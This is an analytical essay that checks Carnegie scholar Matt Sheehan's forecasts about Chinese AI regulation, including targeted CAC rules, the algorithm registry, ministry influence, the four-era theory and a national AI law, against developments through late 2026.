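# Matt Sheehan's Forecasts of Chinese AI Regulation and What Happened

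## Sheehan's papers and what counts as a forecast in them

Matt Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he studies how China develops and regulates artificial intelligence. According to his website, he lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, including time as the World Post's first China correspondent, and later led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. He reads and speaks Mandarin. His papers draw on Chinese regulations, party newspapers and conversations with people who advise the regulators.

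Five of those papers contain expectations about where Chinese AI policy was heading. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 10 July 2023) surveyed the country's first binding AI rules and proposed a model of how officials produce them. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 27 February 2024) gave a longer history of two of those rules. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, August 2024) gathered signs that Chinese scientists and officials had begun to take catastrophic risks seriously.

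Sheehan wrote the other two with his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer. In a July 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan divided Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They argued that the Communist Party tightens its control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. They placed the start of the latest era in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, published in October 2025, Sheehan and Singer (2025) examined a new Chinese safety framework for hints of the standards that might follow.

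Another Carnegie paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), is easy to credit to Sheehan by mistake. It covers the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Sheehan did not co-write it, so the expectations in it don't count for or against him.

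### Who makes the rules, and how binding they are

Most of the forecasts name a kind of document (a regulation, a law, a standard), and some name the body that would issue it. These kinds of document differ a good deal in legal force.

The central body in the early papers is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and online content. It dates from 2014 and belongs to both the party and the government, which Chinese officials call one organization with two nameplates. Its core job is to control what people see online. Sheehan described how the CAC typically makes a rule. One of its bureaus writes a draft with help from outside lawyers and engineers, sometimes more than a hundred of them. The draft circulates among the other bureaus and then among other ministries. The CAC publishes it for public comment, revises it, consults the ministries again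 and issues the final text, which several ministries often co-sign.

Those co-signatories have included the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. In their July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan treated the order of the signatories' names as a partial measure of influence, and noted that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, signed the 2023 rule on generative AI second, after the CAC.

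The State Council, China's cabinet, sits above the ministries. It issues regulations, drafts many bills and publishes a yearly legislative work plan, which is a natural place to look for early notice of a law. The full National People's Congress, China's legislature, meets only once a year, for about ten days. Its Standing Committee (the NPCSC) has about 175 members and passes the vast majority of national laws. On 6 November 2026, the committee adopted a law against cross-border corruption and ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

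The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the first three kinds of document in this table. A separate law covers standards.

| Document | Who writes or issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or NPCSC | Outranks all the others; only a law can define crimes and their punishments |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, over the premier's signature | Ranks below laws and above ministry rules |
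| Ministry rule | One or more ministries or agencies, such as the CAC | Binding, but needs a basis in a law or a State Council act before it can add to anyone's obligations |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies; for AI safety and security, often TC260, a committee under the CAC | Binding if mandatory, voluntary if recommended |

Most of the Chinese AI measures that Sheehan calls "regulations" are ministry rules. They bind companies, but the CAC cannot use them to create duties that have no basis in a higher-ranking legal text. This is one reason a national AI law would matter even though China already has many AI rules.

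Under the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must follow mandatory national standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. The legal site China Justice Observer summarizes the law as banning anyone from making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. In practice, a test in a nominally voluntary standard can also become hard to avoid. Sheehan reported that in 2023 regulators began to withhold acceptance of filings in the algorithm registry, the government database to which developers report how certain algorithms work, until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Sheehan and Singer described the safety framework of September 2025 as non-binding.

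Laws take longer to make than rules. By default, the NPCSC reviews a bill at three separate sessions before voting on it. NPC Observer's *FAQs* says that passage usually takes 6 to 14 months from the first review, and about 10 on average. The drafting beforehand can take years. Nearly every bill that reaches the NPCSC eventually passes, so the uncertainty is mainly about whether and when a bill gets there. A prediction of "a draft law" can also be ambiguous, because government agencies sometimes publish their own drafts before the legislature has seen one. The CAC did this with a cyberbullying bill on 29 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026).

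A targeted, or vertical, rule covers one application of AI, such as recommendation algorithms. A comprehensive, or horizontal, law covers AI across all its uses, and the European Union's AI Act is the standard example. Sheehan granted that no real text is purely one or the other. China's rule on recommendation algorithms, for instance, applies to uses as different as social media feeds and the waiting times that food delivery apps promise. But he judged China's approach up to 2023 to be vertical, and also iterative, meaning that when a rule proved inadequate, regulators issued another to fill the gap.

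### Reverse engineering and the policy funnel

The 2023 paper was the first in a planned series of three, and it used a method Sheehan called reverse engineering. He split a finished rule into its terms, concepts and requirements, then traced each one back to whoever had first put it forward. An unusual phrase is a good place to start, because a search of Chinese state media can show when it first appeared and what people were arguing about at the time.

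Sheehan organized his findings into a proposed "policy funnel" with four layers. The top layer is real-world roots: a new technology, business model or social problem that creates a demand for policy, along with the economic and political conditions that limit the response. The second layer is Xi Jinping's outlook and the party's ideology, which determine what counts as a problem and which answers are acceptable. The third is the "world of ideas", where scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions. The bottom layer is the party and state bureaucracies, which draft the text and fight over who controls it.

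Sheehan's account of a clause on delivery riders shows his method. The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms is mainly about online content, yet Article 20 requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Sheehan traced the clause to a September 2020 magazine exposé on riders who ran red lights to meet delivery times set by algorithms. The exposé drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists. It went viral, state media joined in, and within about a year the protections were in the rule. Advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that the exposé prompted the clause. His account covers all four layers: the apps and their riders, a party that professes to stand for workers, the sociologists and journalists, and the internet censor (the CAC) and its fellow agencies.

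Sheehan wrote that issues "pinball" back and forth between the layers rather than passing through them in order, and in 2024 he added that the process is often ad hoc. But he placed most of the activity on AI in the two lower layers, which depends on a claim that many outside observers would dispute, that Xi was not deciding the details himself.

Sheehan gave three reasons for this view. State media had not described Xi as directing the AI rules, as they often do in other fields. The rules also lacked what he saw as the usual marks of Xi's involvement, a hard line and little patience for trade-offs. And many of their provisions could be traced to particular academics and think tanks. He contrasted this with cases where Xi intervened, including the crackdown on private tutoring, the cancelled share listing of the payments company Ant Group, and the "zero COVID" lockdowns. On AI, he thought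 Xi set the direction and served as a backstop, so that no ministry would contradict Xi's stated wishes but there was room to argue within them.

I find the third reason the most persuasive, if only because it rests on evidence that others could check. The first two rest on a lack of visible signs that Xi was involved, but Sheehan himself said the process happened mostly behind closed doors.

If one man settled the details in private, nobody could predict much about the next rule from workshops, draft standards and law professors' articles.

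One signal Sheehan proposed watching is the work of technical committees, which he concluded gives outsiders a preview of regulation. In 2019, the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up such a committee, which spent its first year on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the detection of illegal content. Binding rules on the first two followed in 2021 and 2022. Sheehan also pointed to a newer committee, founded in September 2023 to work on AI safety and security.

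This method has a weakness, because every case that Sheehan traced had ended in a rule. A researcher who starts from finished rules rarely sees the ideas that were dropped, so early signals will look more reliable in hindsight than they were at the time. A model built on a handful of rules will also fit those rules well, so it is fairer to judge the model by what Sheehan used it to predict. He wrote in 2023 that it "can be used to project the future trajectory of Chinese AI governance". Singer and Sheehan likewise presented their four eras as a way to help anticipate policy, though they warned that Beijing's moves had become harder than ever to foresee.

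### How to score a forecast

Each forecast is scored from its exact wording, since a paraphrase easily turns "could" into "will". The score also depends on the strength of the claim, any date attached to it, and what had happened by early December 2026. A forecast is rated borne out if the event happened as described and within any stated time, and late if it happened after that time. It is rated not borne out if the deadline passed without the event, or if events clearly went the other way. It is rated too vague to score if almost no outcome could have contradicted it. Forecasts in the joint papers are Singer's as much as Sheehan's.

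Much of what Sheehan wrote about the future is not a forecast. In August 2024 he wrote that "one indicator to watch" was whether China would empower or create institutions for frontier AI safety, meaning work on large-scale risks from the most capable systems, but he did not predict whether it would. In 2023 he likewise described the CAC's future leadership as an open question. Conditional statements also need care, because they can be scored only after settling whether the condition was met. For example, Singer and Sheehan wrote that China might feel better placed to impose controls if its economy improved.

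In the 2023 paper, Sheehan writes that "China will continue rolling out targeted AI regulations" in the years ahead. The word "will" makes this a firm forecast, though it has no deadline. It comes true if China issues a new binding rule on a particular use of AI after 10 July 2023. This is easy to check, but the forecast was fairly safe, because China had finalized two such rules and drafted a third in the previous two years. Sheehan should therefore get less credit for a rule that was already in public draft when he wrote than for one on a subject that regulators had not yet taken up.

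Sheehan hedged his forecast about the national AI law, which the State Council had just put on its work plan. He said that there were no firm deadlines but that a draft "could be released in late 2023 or 2024", with six to eighteen months of revision to follow. Those figures imply a finished law between about mid-2024 and mid-2026. Although "could" is literally compatible with any outcome, the dates can be checked. If neither a government agency nor the NPCSC published an official draft by the end of 2024, the timetable was wrong, but the miss should count for less than a failed "will". Elsewhere in the same paper, Sheehan wrote that China would "likely" release such a law in the years ahead. That claim is stronger but undated, and it should be judged separately.

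## Forecasts drawn from the texts of existing rules

Sheehan based his earliest forecasts on a close reading of a rule on recommendation algorithms, a rule on "deep synthesis", and a draft rule on generative AI. The CAC drafted all three between August 2021 and April 2023.

The recommendation rule covers software that chooses what each user sees, from news feeds to shopping apps. Sheehan traced it to a quarrel over Toutiao, a news app run by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In December 2016, ByteDance's founder told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for the stories an outlet featured, but Toutiao left that choice to an algorithm. People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, attacked the idea the same month. In September 2017, its website ran articles against recommendation algorithms on three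 consecutive days. Under the final rule, platforms must adjust their lists of trending topics by hand to fit "mainstream value orientations". Users can switch recommendations off, and companies may not use algorithms for unreasonable price discrimination.

Deep synthesis means using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. The rule requires a digital watermark in all such content, plus a visible label where the content might mislead the public. The CAC finalized the rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

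The text of the deep synthesis rule already covered chatbots, but its drafters had been thinking about faked videos, and it applied only to services provided over the internet. So in April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI that covered almost the same topics with chatbots in mind. The draft required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that no developer of a large language model could be sure of meeting.

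### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

One of Sheehan's best examples of working backwards from a text starts with the odd name of the 2022 rule. The term "deep synthesis" did not appear in Chinese state media before May 2020. Until then, officials and journalists wrote about "deepfakes", which drew wide attention in China in February 2019, when someone swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1990s television drama. Two months later, a subcommittee of the legislature proposed a ban on using technology to fake a person's likeness. After a face-swapping app called Zao topped the download charts that August, the CAC and two other agencies quickly issued a rule requiring labels on fabricated audio and video.

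Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games and video business, stood to lose if regulators treated all AI-generated media as a threat. In May 2020 its in-house think tank published a report calling "deepfake" an unscientific name for the whole field. The report proposed "deep synthesis" instead and urged governments not to rush into regulation. The party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for rules in December 2020. But the CAC's draft of January 2022 had "deep synthesis" in its title, and "deepfake" appeared only in an accompanying article.

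Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the draft. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or the drafters may have picked it up from other people's writing. He also thought the report might have backfired on Tencent, because the regulators adopted the report's broad definition as well as its milder name. The original concern was face-swapping, but the final rule also covered AI-written text.

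A reader who noticed Tencent's term in 2020 would have had about 20 months' notice of the wording of a national rule, but could not have learned from the report whether the CAC would adopt the term.

### More rules, each patching an earlier one

Sheehan's firmest forecast in 2023 was that China would keep issuing targeted rules. He also described the process as iterative, which implied that new rules would fix problems in the old ones. The table lists the two rules that were final when he wrote and three that followed.

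| Rule | Issued | In force | Signatories, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry, market regulator |
| Deep synthesis | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry |
| Generative AI | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC, NDRC, education ministry, science ministry, industry ministry, police ministry, broadcasting regulator |
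| Labelling of AI-generated content | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry, broadcasting regulator |
| Human-like interaction services | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | CAC, NDRC, industry ministry, police ministry, market regulator |

Sheehan deserves almost no credit for forecasting the generative AI rule. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the agency's leadership approved the rule on 23 May 2023. The order is dated 10 July, the day Sheehan's paper came out.

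Forecasting how much the draft would change was harder. As PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains, the CAC dropped the fines and the power to end a service that were in the draft, and added articles encouraging the development of the technology. The final rule also exempts companies and research institutes that build generative AI without offering it to the public. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) credits the change to scholars who published proposed amendments and to companies, especially Baidu, that lobbied quietly. Sheehan had reported the debate in 2023 and called the accuracy requirement potentially insurmountable, but he did not predict which side would win.

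The rule gave companies no way to measure their compliance. TC260 supplied one in October 2023 with a draft set of tests. As Sheehan summarized them, objectionable material had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, so a developer could not pass by making it refuse everything. These requirements later developed into a national standard, recommended rather than mandatory, which took effect on 1 November 2025, according to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

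The labelling rules are the clearest case of patching. The 2019 rule on audio and video required conspicuous labels without specifying which content needed them or what they should look like. The deep synthesis rule was more precise, and a 2023 technical standard clarified its watermark requirements. The 2025 rules require both visible notices and metadata tags, and a national standard with the technical details took effect on the same day as the rules.

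The 2026 rule on human-like interaction services is a better test, because nobody had drafted anything like it when Sheehan wrote. It covers AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Even so, some of its ideas appear in earlier rules. The recommendation rule told companies not to build algorithms that get users addicted, and the generative AI rule included a vague call to combat addiction, which regulators did not follow up. The new rule is more specific. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must remind users how long they have been talking after every two consecutive hours, let them leave without obstruction, and contact a guardian or emergency contact when someone appears to be in danger.

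Two months after the CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025, Singer and Sheehan (2026) made some of their most specific predictions about it in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. The draft required companies to get each user's separate consent before training their models on that user's conversations. Singer and Sheehan called this provision "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely", since almost all Chinese developers train on such data. They also thought the CAC was unlikely to apply such strict requirements to every chatbot, although the draft's definition was loose enough to allow it.

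Both predictions came true six weeks later. The final rule requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information, and it excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. But the CAC made the rule stricter for minors. The draft would have let them use emotional companionship services with a guardian's permission, whereas the final text bans virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors.

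More measures followed or were being prepared. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) list ethics review measures from ten departments and a CAC draft on digital humans (computer-generated people shown on screen) in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. Zhao adds a measure on AI agents in *China's new AI rules*, and says the new measures on ethics, agents and human-like AI fill gaps in the earlier rules.

Sheehan correctly forecast more targeted rules and how they would accumulate. He listed autonomous vehicles, financial technology and frontier AI research as areas into which regulation might move, but not emotional dependence on chatbots. TC260 provided a better clue in its safety framework of September 2025, which listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk three months before the CAC published its draft. That fits Sheehan's advice to watch the technical committees, but it gave much shorter notice than the years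 of committee work behind the first two rules.

### The algorithm registry

Sheehan called the algorithm registry "regulatory scaffolding", a tool that ministries could easily build into later rules. He said they "can" do this, so he was describing a possibility more than making a firm forecast.

The legal scholar Liu Deliang had proposed a registry of algorithms after a student died in 2016 following bogus medical treatment, which the student had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. Liu wanted the public to be able to find out whether Baidu was tampering with results for money. Years later, an expert whom the CAC consulted on the recommendation rule pointed to a directory of the algorithms that New York City's agencies used. China's registry instead covers private companies, and the government sees far more of each filing than the public does. Sheehan found a user manual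 on the registry's website showing that companies had to list the datasets behind an algorithm and declare any biometric data. Little of this information appeared in the published entries. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

Later rules did reuse the registry. The deep synthesis rule added a separate process for companies that supply the technology to others, and the generative AI rule kept the filing duty. The 2026 rule on human-like services also keeps it and adds a safety assessment that providers must send to the provincial branch of the CAC before launch. Providers need another assessment when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that a service has completed the required assessments and filings before listing it.

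But calling all of this "the registry" conflates two separate filings. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues in *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a generative AI product needs one filing for its algorithms, with the central CAC, and another for the service itself, through the provincial CAC. When Singer and Sheehan reported in 2025 that approvals for the algorithm registry were accelerating, the figures they gave were for filings of generative AI services. Regulators had therefore reused the algorithm registry and also created a separate filing process for generative AI services.

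| Date | Generative AI services filed, in total | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 238 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 446 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 497 |

The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from a Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) report covered in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The newest figure comes from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals work out to about 20 new services a month in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in 2026. Another 955 applications that only use a model already on file had gone through a simpler local registration. The services added in September and October 2026 included one for human-like interaction.

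Singer and Sheehan took the faster approvals in 2024 as a sign that regulators had grown confident they could control what chatbots produce. They may be right, but the approval totals don't show how many applications the CAC rejected or how long the others waited, and a surge in new products would produce the same increase.

### Which ministries gained

Sheehan wrote in 2023 that the CAC's lead "may grow more tenuous" as regulation moved beyond online content. He thought the Ministry of Science and Technology might become more prominent, because regulators were beginning to look at the underlying technology and a government restructuring looked likely to favour the ministry. He was more confident about the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which he said would "likely" take on a greater role once regulation reached industrial and commercial uses.

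The CAC's name comes first on every rule in the table of signatories. The agency seems to have taken on new subjects as the regulations expanded. The clearest example is the companion rule, which the CAC drafted even though emotional dependence and suicide are not closely related to news censorship. Different bureaus within the agency appear to have led the drafting of different rules. Sheehan noted that outsiders can sometimes infer which bureau led from the one that receives public comments. By that measure, one bureau appears to have drafted the recommendation and deep synthesis rules, and another the generative AI rule. The notice for the companion draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), directs comments to a third, the bureau for network management technology.

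The industry ministry appears to have gained influence over AI regulation in areas further from the internet, much as Sheehan expected. It issued a system of standards for humanoid robots in 2026. Latham & Watkins links to the ethics review measures on the ministry's website rather than the CAC's, which is weak evidence that the ministry led that work.

The science ministry's rise was brief, at least in the CAC's rules. It had signed neither of the first two, then signed the generative AI rule, which Sheehan had linked to its possible return. It did not sign the labelling rules or the companion rule. Sheehan wrote only that the ministry's profile "may" rise, so almost no outcome could have contradicted him.

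Sheehan's 2023 paper never mentions the NDRC. Three days after he published it, the CAC released the final generative AI rule with the NDRC as second signatory, ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan later attributed the NDRC's new influence to the state of the economy, explaining that officials wanted someone to check whether new rules would hurt growth and business confidence, and the NDRC took on that work. It was also the second signatory of the AI companion rule, according to the translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The NDRC did not sign the labelling rules, which suggests that it joins when a measure could be costly for the industry, though three rules are too few to be sure.

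Sheehan had not predicted that the NDRC would stay out, so this is an omission rather than a failed forecast. But it shows a limit of forecasting from finished texts. The first two rules indicate which agencies cared about online content in 2021 and 2022. The NDRC, the economic planning agency, had signed neither rule and became involved because of an economic slump and a foreign chatbot.

### Control when strong, growth when weak

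Singer and Sheehan's July 2025 theory could explain such changes. It holds that the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. A strong economy also encourages tighter control, and a weak one looser control, because a booming economy can absorb the cost of a crackdown. The table shows both factors in each of their four eras.

| Era | Confidence in China's technology | Economy | Policy |
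|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go (2017 to early 2020) | Still catching up | Growth of around 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
| Crackdown (2020 to late 2022) | High, especially in facial recognition | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | First AI rules, large fines on technology companies |
| Catch-Up (late 2022 to early 2025) | Shaken by ChatGPT and US chip controls | 3.1% growth in 2022, then high youth unemployment | Softened generative AI rule |
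| Crossroads (from early 2025) | Restored by the Chinese company DeepSeek | Weak, with venture funding for AI startups down by almost half | Unsettled |

They thought 2025 was so hard to predict because, in the fourth era, technological confidence and economic growth were moving in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. Confidence made tighter control more likely, but the weak economy was a reason for restraint. They saw early signs of tightening, including the labelling rules and reports that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports, but said it was unclear how far this would go.

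The theory summarizes the turn from the crackdown to the softened rule of 2023 well, but it fits the Go-Go years less well. Singer and Sheehan wrote that when the economy boomed and AI companies thrived, the obvious choice for China was control. Yet the government made few rules in those years, even though growth was healthy and Chinese startups attracted 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017. They argue that leaders still felt behind and that the technology was too new for anyone to have written rules for it. That is plausible, but it means that feeling behind outweighed a strong economy. This would be useful to know for 2025, when the two factors conflicted again.

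The timing of two sets of rules also fits this account poorly. The CAC issued its harsh draft on generative AI in April 2023, five months into a period of supposed loosening. The paper's explanation is that regulators were still following their old approach. The CAC published a draft of the labelling rules in September 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough, so renewed confidence cannot have prompted them.

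Events after July 2025 are a fairer test. Official confidence in AI seems to have lasted, judging by China Daily's *China steps up AI growth, governance* (2026), which put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025. The companion rule brought new duties and fines of up to 200,000 yuan, whereas the 2023 rule had dropped its fines. That is a step towards control, though the fines are trivial for a large company and the CAC narrowed the rule before issuing it. Singer and Sheehan had written in February 2026 that China's progress had probably emboldened regulators "somewhat". A simpler explanation for the rule is that Chinese policy experts had been reading about American teenagers and chatbots.

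In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict the overseas deployment of certain models, but not access through websites and programming interfaces, and it would exempt technology already public through open-source releases. This is consistent with the theory, since a government that believes it has something worth withholding might well restrict exports. But China might also have been responding to four years of US restrictions on chips. The proposal also concerns what leaves the country, whereas most of the theory's evidence concerns limits on what companies may build or say at home.

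No result since July 2025 could have counted clearly against Singer and Sheehan's theory. They could attribute tighter control to Beijing's confidence and restraint to the economy, and a mixture, which is roughly what happened, fits the theory best. The theory is too vague to score for the Crossroads era, and Singer and Sheehan came close to admitting this when they said that Beijing's moves had become harder to anticipate. It could be tested if both factors favored the same outcome again. For example, looser rules under confident leaders and a strong economy would contradict it. The test would need a measure of the leaders' confidence that does not depend on the rules themselves, or the argument would be circular.

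## The forecast of a national AI law, drawn from official plans

Sheehan's forecast of a national AI law is easier to check than most of what he inferred from the rules because he gave dates. He said China "will likely release" such a law "in the years ahead", and suggested in July 2023 that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision.

A draft issued in December 2023 and revised for six months would have become law in June 2024. One issued in December 2024 and revised for eighteen months would have become law in June 2026. By early December 2026, the NPCSC had not passed an AI law, and there was no sign of an official draft.

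Sheehan based the forecast partly on the State Council's June 2023 announcement that it would begin preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law that year for submission to the legislature. Chinese scholars expected the draft to build on the existing rules and tie them together.

Sheehan also relied on the precedent of internet regulation. For much of the 2000s and early 2010s, ministries governed the internet through narrow rules, which the legislature later drew on for the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. He thought China appeared to be following the same approach for AI, but faster.

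### The Cybersecurity Law as a precedent

The NPCSC first reviewed the Cybersecurity Law in June 2015 and published the draft the next month. It published a second draft in July 2016 and passed the law on 7 November 2016, 16 months after the first public draft and within Sheehan's range of six to eighteen months. The law took effect in June 2017. The Personal Information Protection Law took ten months from its first review in October 2020 to its passage in August 2021.

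Sheehan's estimate of the revision time was sensible, but he was wrong about when a first draft would appear, and the precedent was much less help with that. China had been issuing internet rules since about 2000, some 15 years before the draft Cybersecurity Law. Its first binding rule on algorithms dates from December 2021, so a draft AI law by the end of 2024 would have taken only three years. Sheehan expected the process to speed up, but he gave little reason to think it would go five times as fast.

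The Cybersecurity Law now does some of what a national AI law would do. In October 2025 the NPCSC amended it, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't set out detailed duties for developers, and it falls short of the comprehensive law that Sheehan forecast. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the amendment a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. If regulators agree, they may feel less need for a separate law to support their rules.

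### The bill in the legislative plans

The State Council's yearly plans show the bill losing its place and then partly recovering it.

| Plan published | What the State Council planned to do | Names an AI bill? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Prepare to submit a draft Artificial Intelligence Law to the NPCSC | Yes |
| May 2024 | The same | Yes |
| May 2025 | Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI | No |
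| May 2026 | Speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI | No |

The 2023 wording was weaker than it may sound, because the State Council distinguishes between bills it will submit during the year and bills it is only preparing to submit. The AI law was only ever in the second group, and it was dropped from that group in 2025. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the State Council would submit a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law and was preparing to submit a law on cybercrime. The traffic bill was on the NPCSC's agenda in August 2026, according to Xinhua.

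The 2026 plan revived the goal of "comprehensive legislation" on AI but did not list the bill that had been named earlier. In Sun's (2026) translation in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, the plan also calls for faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security, supply chains and the main uses of AI. "Comprehensive legislation" could therefore mean one large law or a framework law accompanied by several others. AI was not prominent enough to appear in Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a short official summary in English that mentions teachers, childcare and state-owned assets.

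The NPCSC publishes its own plan, and AI ranks low there too. Its 2026 plan lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review (全国人大常委会 2026). Preparatory projects come below these, starting with 22 named laws and ending with four subjects that have no bill title: the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, online abuse, and the healthy development of AI. The bodies concerned are to proceed with research and drafting, and any review will depend on circumstances. The 2025 plan treated AI in much the same way.

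A bill's category in the plan was a rough guide to its chances of reaching the agenda within the year. According to Xinhua's August list and its list for the November session, at least eight of the 19 first-review bills were on the agenda in August or November 2026, compared with one of the 22 named preparatory laws (a revision of the Lawyers Law). But the August agenda also included a revision of the National Defence Mobilization Law, which the plan does not name.

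A law's place on the preparatory list is an even weaker guide to when it will pass. Chinese officials have been working on a telecommunications law for decades, and it is still on the 2026 list. Online abuse appears in the same sentence of the plan as AI, yet the CAC published a draft law on online abuse in July. Once a bill is ready, it can pass quickly. The NPCSC first took up the law against cross-border corruption in late August and passed it on 6 November.

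A listing shows that an institution has taken on a subject, but not that a full text exists or that the ministries agree on one. Sheehan's earliest date depended on a text being written and agreed within about six months of the announcement.

### Official statements in 2026

Officials talked about the law more and more during 2026. In March the NPCSC promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to Global Times' *外媒关注中国高质量立法* (2026). Committee member Xu Anbiao told the paper that countries everywhere were struggling to balance regulating AI with protecting its development. Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up the research, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

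By the summer, officials were again calling it the AI Law. On 31 July Jiang Yi, the NDRC's spokesman, said China would speed up its legislative process, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported that Jiang also spoke of monitoring AI's risks and responding to its effects on employment and incomes. On 23 October the party's central commission for cybersecurity called for "foundational" AI legislation in its plan for the five years to 2030, which Beijing News's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026) summarized.

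On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise the next day and noted that China still had no unified national law on AI. Xinhua's report on the NPCSC session that ended on 6 November lists no AI law among those adopted, and no AI bill had been on the agenda.

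The move from "research" to a named law suggests that the work is real, although none of these officials gave a date. Even if the NPCSC took up a bill in late December 2026, it would usually pass 6 to 14 months later, between mid-2027 and early 2028. That would be at least a year after Sheehan's window closed. The committee worked faster on the corruption law, but an AI law would affect far more ministries and companies.

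### The scholars' drafts

Several unofficial drafts appeared on Sheehan's schedule. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023 and a revised version in 2024. Its central proposal would require companies to get a permit to develop or offer the kinds of AI on a government "negative list", with a lighter filing requirement for all other AI. In March 2024 a second group, which included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft with special duties for "critical" AI. Caixin reported in October 2026 that Zhejiang University had also produced a draft.

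None of these counts as the draft that Sheehan forecast, because scholars wrote them as proposals and no government body adopted them. They are good evidence for the "world of ideas" in his policy funnel, and useful reading for anyone who wants to know what an official bill might contain.

But scholars' proposals are poor evidence of when a law will pass. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also published a proposed law on personal information in 2006, 15 years before China passed its Personal Information Protection Law.

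### Why the law was delayed

In their July 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan attributed the delay to the push for development after ChatGPT, when China made incremental changes to its existing rules instead. They did not mention the dates Sheehan had given two years earlier.

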